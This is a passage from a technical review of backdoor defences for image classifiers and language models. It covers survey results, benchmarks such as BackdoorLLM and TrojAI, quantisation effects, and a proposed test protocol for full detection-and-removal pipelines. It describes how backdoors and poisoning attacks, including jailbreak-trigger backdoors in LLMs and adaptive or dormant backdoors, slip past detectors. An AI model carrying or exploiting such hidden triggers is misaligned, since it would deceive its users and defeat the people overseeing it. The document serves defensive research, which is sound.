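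The 2024 paper also shows how to produce a complete clean model when the correct labels are close to what it calls a Fourier-heavy function. Such a function, for example a shallow decision tree, is a sum of simple yes-or-no patterns in the inputs, each with a substantial weight. An attacker who changes only a few answers can't hide any of these patterns, because each affects the answers on too many inputs. The defender uses a known algorithm to find the patterns in the suspect model, then estimates their weights again from trusted data. Because the patterns come from the correct labels, the new model keeps none of the attacker's choices.

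All these guarantees depend on knowing what kind of function produces the correct labels. Nobody has shown that the correct label of a road-sign photograph is close to a linear or Fourier-heavy function of its pixels. Photographs are also nothing like the uniformly random inputs the proofs require. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods could work on practical models.

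### What this means for pipelines

No pipeline can guarantee that it will detect every backdoor, but nobody has proved that the backdoors found in practice are undetectable. The impossibility proofs assume either a model built around a cryptographic secret or a defender who assumes nothing about the data. These results don't contradict the high detection rates measured for patches, warps or repeated target sentences, but those rates don't carry over to an attacker who violates the detector's assumptions.

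A defender should avoid making removal depend entirely on whether a detector flags a model. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 backdoored models and removal works on 95% of the models it is applied to. If the defender repairs only the flagged models, about 86 of the 100 end up free of the backdoor. Repairing every model, flagged or not, would raise that to 95, assuming removal works equally well on the models the detector missed, but clean models would also lose some accuracy.

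Some backdoors may survive the repair, so it also helps to limit what a compromised model can do. Microsoft recommends giving AI agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in isolation, restricting their network access and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

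## How should a pipeline be tested across attack families?

Every detector and trigger search relies on assumptions about the attack, so a test should show which attack families the pipeline can handle. Most published tests cover only a few families, usually old ones. Larger benchmarks cover more, but the main ones score detection and removal separately, so they don't measure how often a whole pipeline makes a backdoored model safe.

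### What defence papers test

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on security and machine learning. Most papers use about three data sets, one to three kinds of network and one to five attacks. BadNets patches and blended pictures are the most common attacks, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet-1K. (The paper's conclusion says that 73% use only the two small sets, which is a stronger claim than the one in its introduction.)

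About 58% of the 183 papers consider an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at machine-learning ones (55%). Only 9 report how stealthy their attacks are. Stealth matters because an attack can be hard to see in the image but stand out in the network's internal features, as WaNet's warps do, or the reverse, as with Adap-Blend. Testing against five attacks that all stand out in the same place may reveal little more than testing against one.

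The papers also leave out much of what a user needs to know. At machine-learning conferences, about 65% report ASR and 48% report clean accuracy, compared with 80% and 39% at security conferences. Only about 5% give running times, and most don't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

Less than 5% of the defences in the survey combine different stages of training, such as filtering the data first and repairing the model afterwards. This figure doesn't measure how many combine detection, inversion and removal. Neural Cleanse, for example, does all three after training, so it counts as a single-stage defence.

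### What happened on harder data

Abad and colleagues then tested 16 defences themselves (the paper sometimes says 15) on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used four network designs and five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor (whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation). Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and they also ran each defence on unpoisoned data. The 2,798 successful runs behind the main results took more than 170 days of computing time.

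On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift kept clean accuracy high (about 71%) and the attack success rate low (at most 0.7%) against patch, blended-image and warping triggers. The other defences mostly left the backdoor working or severely reduced clean accuracy. Metasift works before training, so it cannot help a buyer with a finished model. On CIFAR-100, an easier dataset, its clean accuracy was only about 12%.

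The table gives average clean accuracy over the four network designs in the runs without poisoning. These runs show how much of the damage comes from the defence itself.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| ABL, which uses the speed at which models learn triggered examples | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| NAD, which trains the model to imitate a "teacher" | 68.3% | 0.1% |
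| Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to a replaceable part of the network | 55.3% | 14.7% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 70.9% |

ABL looks harmless here, but its clean accuracy dropped to 0.2% when 0.5% of the ImageNet-1K data was poisoned. A defence must therefore be tested on both clean and backdoored models.

ASR means little once a model has collapsed. After NAD, the ImageNet-1K models classified 0.1% of images correctly, the accuracy of a model that predicts the same class for every image, and their average ASR was about 50%. Such a model has an ASR of 100% if that class is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise, so perhaps half of the collapsed models always predicted the target class.

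Some of the attacks hardly worked even without a defence. On ImageNet-1K, Narcissus had an ASR of at most 1.7% and AdvDoor of less than 0.1%, so a low ASR after a defence would not show that the defence worked. WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-100 was between 34% and 48% before any defence, so a defence that left it at 40% might have done nothing.

Averages over attacks also hide failures. On CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB, which plants its own defensive backdoor during training, reduced the ASR of simple, localised triggers to 1% or less, but NAD's average ASR over all attacks was about 25% on the convolutional networks. Narcissus was much harder to stop, and the most usable result against it was Trap and Replace's ASR of 22%, with clean accuracy down to 53%. Tests should still include old attacks such as BadNets, which kept an ASR of 93.8% against one defence that clusters the training data.

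The set of attacks behind an average can also change without the reader noticing. A clean-label attack such as Narcissus alters only images of the target class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so it cannot reach a 5% poisoning rate. When the rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 1% to 5%, NAD's average ASR fell from 33.2% to 20.5% and PDB's from 36.7% to 22.0%. Part of this improvement probably comes from the hardest attack dropping out of the average.

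In ten trials of the same patch attack on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half. A good result from a single run per setting could therefore easily be due to luck.

### A consistency score that rewards broken models

To measure whether a defence works equally well on different data sets, Abad and colleagues introduce the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For defence d in experiment e, let ASR(d, e, i) be the attack success rate on data set i, and let μ(d, e) be its mean over all the data sets. Then

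MADS(d) = average over e and i of |ASR(d, e, i) − μ(d, e)|.

Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 5% on MNIST, 35% on CIFAR-100 and 80% on ImageNet-1K. The mean is 40%, and the three results differ from it by 35, 5 and 40 points. The score for this experiment is the average of those differences, 26.7 points. A lower score is better because it means the results vary less.

MADS doesn't include clean accuracy. A defence that makes every model give the same wrong answer has an ASR of 0% on all three sets and a perfect MADS of zero. A useless defence that leaves ASR at 95% on all three also has a MADS of zero. The three defences with a MADS closest to zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. The first two badly damaged the ImageNet-1K models, and PDB failed on ImageNet-1K altogether. Abad and colleagues point this out. MADS is more useful if the tester first excludes any defence that loses more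 than, say, two points of clean accuracy on any data set, and then reports the ASRs alongside it.

### Detectors and default settings

Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and ran three detectors on them: Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, which adds adversarial noise to neurons. The detectors caught successful patch and AdvDoor attacks on several network designs, but missed successful Narcissus attacks. UNICORN missed them even though it searches many kinds of input change, so a broad search evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch a clean-label attack like Narcissus. The test included no clean models, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

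All of these experiments used images, and the researchers kept each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably underestimates several defences. Default settings are a reasonable choice because a buyer would rarely have the information to tune a defence to an unknown attack. However, some of the ImageNet-1K models may have collapsed because the settings did not suit a larger data set. A fairer comparison would also test a version of each defence tuned with equal effort. Lukas and Kerschbaum's method of tuning on a known, planted backdoor would be one way to do this without revealing the real one.

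### What the benchmarks score

BackdoorBench is a standard framework for comparing defences on image classifiers. Abad and colleagues say it covers 12 defences under a limited range of assumptions about the attacker.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides eight attacks and seven defences for language models that write free text. It measures ASR with and without the trigger, and also measures perplexity in the defence tests. It tests the defences on five data-poisoning attacks against one model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The attacker wants the model either to refuse ordinary requests or to comply with harmful ones (a jailbreak). The table shows the average ASR over the five attacks.

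| Defence | Refusal backdoors | Jailbreak backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Decoding (how the model picks its next word) | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW, a form of consistency training | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

(The paper's defence table gives 96.1% for jailbreaks without a defence, but its five figures are identical to those for a different task, sentiment classification. The 84.2% here comes from the paper's own jailbreak experiments.)

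The attack methods were the same in both columns, and only the target changed. CROW nearly eliminated the refusal backdoors but had no effect on the jailbreaks. A tester who groups attacks only by trigger would miss this difference. Even without a backdoor, the model complied with 26.3% of harmful requests that carried a trigger, so CleanGen's 42.2% is only 15.9 percentage points above the baseline.

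Perplexity is a poor measure of how a repair affects a chatbot's usefulness. It hardly changed after CROW or fine-tuning, but it might also stay low in a model that had begun to refuse harmless questions. Li and colleagues also left out defences against weight-editing attacks and attacks on the model's reasoning steps, because no public implementations were available.

TrojAI tested defences on a larger scale. Reese and colleagues report that its organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, for image, language, cybersecurity and game-playing tasks. Teams submitted sealed programs, which the organisers ran on hidden models without internet access, so the teams could not examine the test models by hand. In later rounds, teams received fewer practice models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored.

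The organisers first scored detection by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% probability of being backdoored, the penalty is 2.3; at 100%, it is infinite. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and some learned to avoid extreme values. The programme later switched to AUC, but that isn't enough for a pipeline either, because the next step needs a yes-or-no decision and a detector with a high AUC can still have a badly chosen threshold.

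The removal rounds used the score described earlier, where 1 is perfect. For a clean model, the score is the share of performance retained. On image classifiers, a simple pruning method scored 0.52 and left clean models with only 51% accuracy. PSMA, which rejects or corrects suspicious activity inside the network, scored 0.97. It had learned to do this from 288 earlier TrojAI classifiers, half of them with patch triggers, using triggered examples from those models. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles attack families that those classifiers didn't contain.

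TrojAI also tested whether detectors worked outside the round they were built for. The organisers took detectors from three successive image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well in its own round and poorly in both others. Another team's submissions worked on more of the other rounds as the programme went on, though still unevenly. The three rounds shared a task and fell within seven months, so they differed much less than, say, patches and writing styles do.

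None of these tests scores all three steps together. TrojAI comes closest, since it scores both detection and removal, but in separate rounds. A removal entry can earn a high score without recovering a trigger, and a detection entry doesn't have to pass anything on to a removal step.

### The version that people use

Companies often compress a model before they deploy it, for example by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values and a 4-bit weight only 16. A defender who scans the original model may therefore be testing a slightly different model from the one users get.

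In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) put a 3×3 white square on 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset, then trained one network on each dataset. They ran five detectors on each network at full precision and after quantisation to 8 and 4 bits.

| Data set and precision | Clean accuracy | ASR | Neural Cleanse | Other four detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
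| CIFAR-10, full | 90.8% | 99.8% | Detected | All missed |
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Missed | All missed |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | Missed | All missed |
| Traffic signs, full | 96.0% | 99.4% | Detected | All missed |
| Traffic signs, 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Missed | All missed |
| Traffic signs, 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Detected | All missed |

The backdoors survived compression, and BackdoorLLM reports the same for quantisation. The evidence that compression breaks detectors is much weaker. Pandey and Ye describe a fall in the detection rate from 20% to 0%, but that is a fall from two detections out of ten to none, and both were by Neural Cleanse. The other four detectors missed a plain white square trigger even at full precision, so their detection rates could not fall. Pandey and Ye tested no other attack or network design and report no false-alarm rates.

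Neural Cleanse's failure at 8 bits also looks odd. At full precision on CIFAR-10, the mask for the target class had a norm of 215.6, against a median of 282.1. After 8-bit quantisation, every class had exactly the same norm, 27.9. Pandey and Ye think that rounding the weights creates flat regions where the search fails. Alternatively, the quantised software may have given the search no usable gradient, so that only the size penalty shaped the masks. In that case, the detector could still work if it searched a full-precision copy with the same rounded weights. The 4-bit tests used a similar setup, and Neural Cleanse did find the traffic-sign backdoor in those tests.

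Even the successful detection might have been a poor starting point for repair. A mask covering a 3×3 square needs a norm of 9, or 27 if each colour counts separately, so a norm of 215.6 suggests that the search found something quite different from the planted trigger.

Pandey and Ye advise running detectors before quantisation. That is sensible for this attack, but they also cite backdoors that stay dormant until someone quantises the model, so a defender has to check the model both before and after quantisation.

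### Following 1,000 models through a pipeline

An invented example shows how errors accumulate across the pipeline's stages. A company checks 1,000 models, of which 20 have backdoors. Its detector catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The trigger search finds a usable trigger for 80% of the backdoored models it receives, and unlearning then removes 90% of those backdoors.

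- The detector catches 18 of the 20 backdoored models and flags 49 of the 980 clean ones.
- The search finds usable triggers for about 14 of the 18.
- Unlearning removes the backdoor from about 13 of those 14.

The pipeline removes the backdoor from 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 65% of the backdoored models, although each step succeeds at least 80% of the time. Of the seven that remain backdoored, the detector missed two, inversion found no usable trigger in about four, and repair failed on one or two. The company also alters 49 clean models if it repairs everything it flags. Inversion will find a working trigger in many of these, because clean models have natural triggers.

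Only 18 of the 67 flagged models, or 27%, have a backdoor. If half of the 1,000 models had backdoors, as in TrojAI's collection, the same detector would flag 450 backdoored models and 25 clean ones, and 95% of its alarms would be correct. A half-and-half test set measures both error rates efficiently, but a company has to recalculate the share of correct alarms for the mix of models it expects.

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the pipeline's overall rate only if each rate is measured on the models that the step actually receives. The trigger search receives the models that the detector has caught, which may be the easy ones. Testing each step on a separate collection of models can therefore give the wrong overall rate.

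The total of 13 can also hide a complete failure. Suppose the 20 backdoors belong to three families:

| Family | Backdoored models | Detected | Usable trigger | Cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Warp | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Clean-label | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 18 | 14 | 13 |

An attacker who knows these results will choose the clean-label attack, and the pipeline will then remove no backdoors. The trigger search fails on every clean-label model the detector catches, so the detector's 60% detection rate for that family looks tolerable only when considered on its own.

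### A test protocol

A better test can borrow much from existing work. The parts without a published source are inferences from the results and the example above.

1. **Hold out whole families.** The developers tune every threshold on some families, such as patches and blended pictures, and the testers then use others, such as warps and clean-label attacks. For language models, fixed phrases could serve for tuning, with styles and topics held out. The families should also differ in their targets, given the gap between refusals and jailbreaks. Abad and colleagues recommend variety over sheer numbers, and TrojAI's exchange of detectors between rounds is a partial precedent. Holding out entire families goes further than either.

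2. **Check that the attack works.** Pandey and Ye required an ASR above 95% and clean accuracy above 85% before testing a detector. A fixed limit like this would exclude some weaker attacks that still matter, so a tester could instead report the ASR before and after the defence and treat attacks that never worked as untested.

3. **Include enough clean models.** Abad and colleagues ask for results without an attack, and TrojAI mixes clean models into both kinds of round. Neither source says how many a pipeline test needs. If a detector raises no false alarms on ten clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% (at the usual 95% confidence level). It takes 59 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 5%. The testers should put these models through the whole pipeline and measure the harm to normal behaviour, class by class where possible.

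4. **Pass on the real output.** The trigger search should receive the models that the detector flagged, including the false alarms, and the removal step should receive whatever the search produced. The testers then measure ASR with the attacker's real trigger, which the pipeline never sees. A second run can give the removal step the real trigger, as Wang and colleagues did for Neural Cleanse, to show how much the reconstruction costs. The benchmarks above offer no model for scoring the full chain.

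5. **Report every family.** The main result would be the share of backdoored models cured in each family, then the average and the worst. The worst figure needs some care. If a pipeline's true success rate is 90% for each of eight families, and each family has ten models, there is still a 44% chance that at least one family will show 70% or less. Abad and colleagues recommend repeated runs with a measure of spread. Reporting the worst family is an inference from how much the averages conceal.

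6. **Attack the weakest step.** Abad and colleagues say that every evaluation should include an adaptive attacker. For a pipeline, that attacker has to defeat only one step. The test should therefore include an attack aimed at the detector, such as backdoors in many classes; one aimed at the search, such as a backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger; and one aimed at removal, such as Lukas and Kerschbaum's attacks on their own repair method. This division by steps has no published source, but the score for each attack should still be the share of models that the whole pipeline cures.

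7. **Test the deployed version.** Pandey and Ye recommend validating a defence at the precision, on the hardware and with the kind of data that users will have. The testers should scan the model before and after compression, and measure ASR again on the final version.

8. **Count the full cost.** Abad and colleagues want running times compared with a run without the defence on the same hardware. In their experiments, three defences failed to finish within ten hours, and some runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. A run that doesn't finish should count as a failure, because leaving it out flatters the average. The testers should also list the clean examples, reference models and practice backdoors that each step needs.

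A modest version is feasible. Eight attack families, two data sets and two network designs, with ten backdoored models for each combination, come to 320 models. Adding 60 clean models for each pairing of data set and design brings the total to 560. The experiments by Abad and colleagues averaged about an hour and a half each, and at that rate one pass would take about five weeks on a single processor. Adaptive attacks and slow trigger searches would add to this time. Testers can save some work by reusing the models that TrojAI has released, though its hidden test models stop being useful once they become public.
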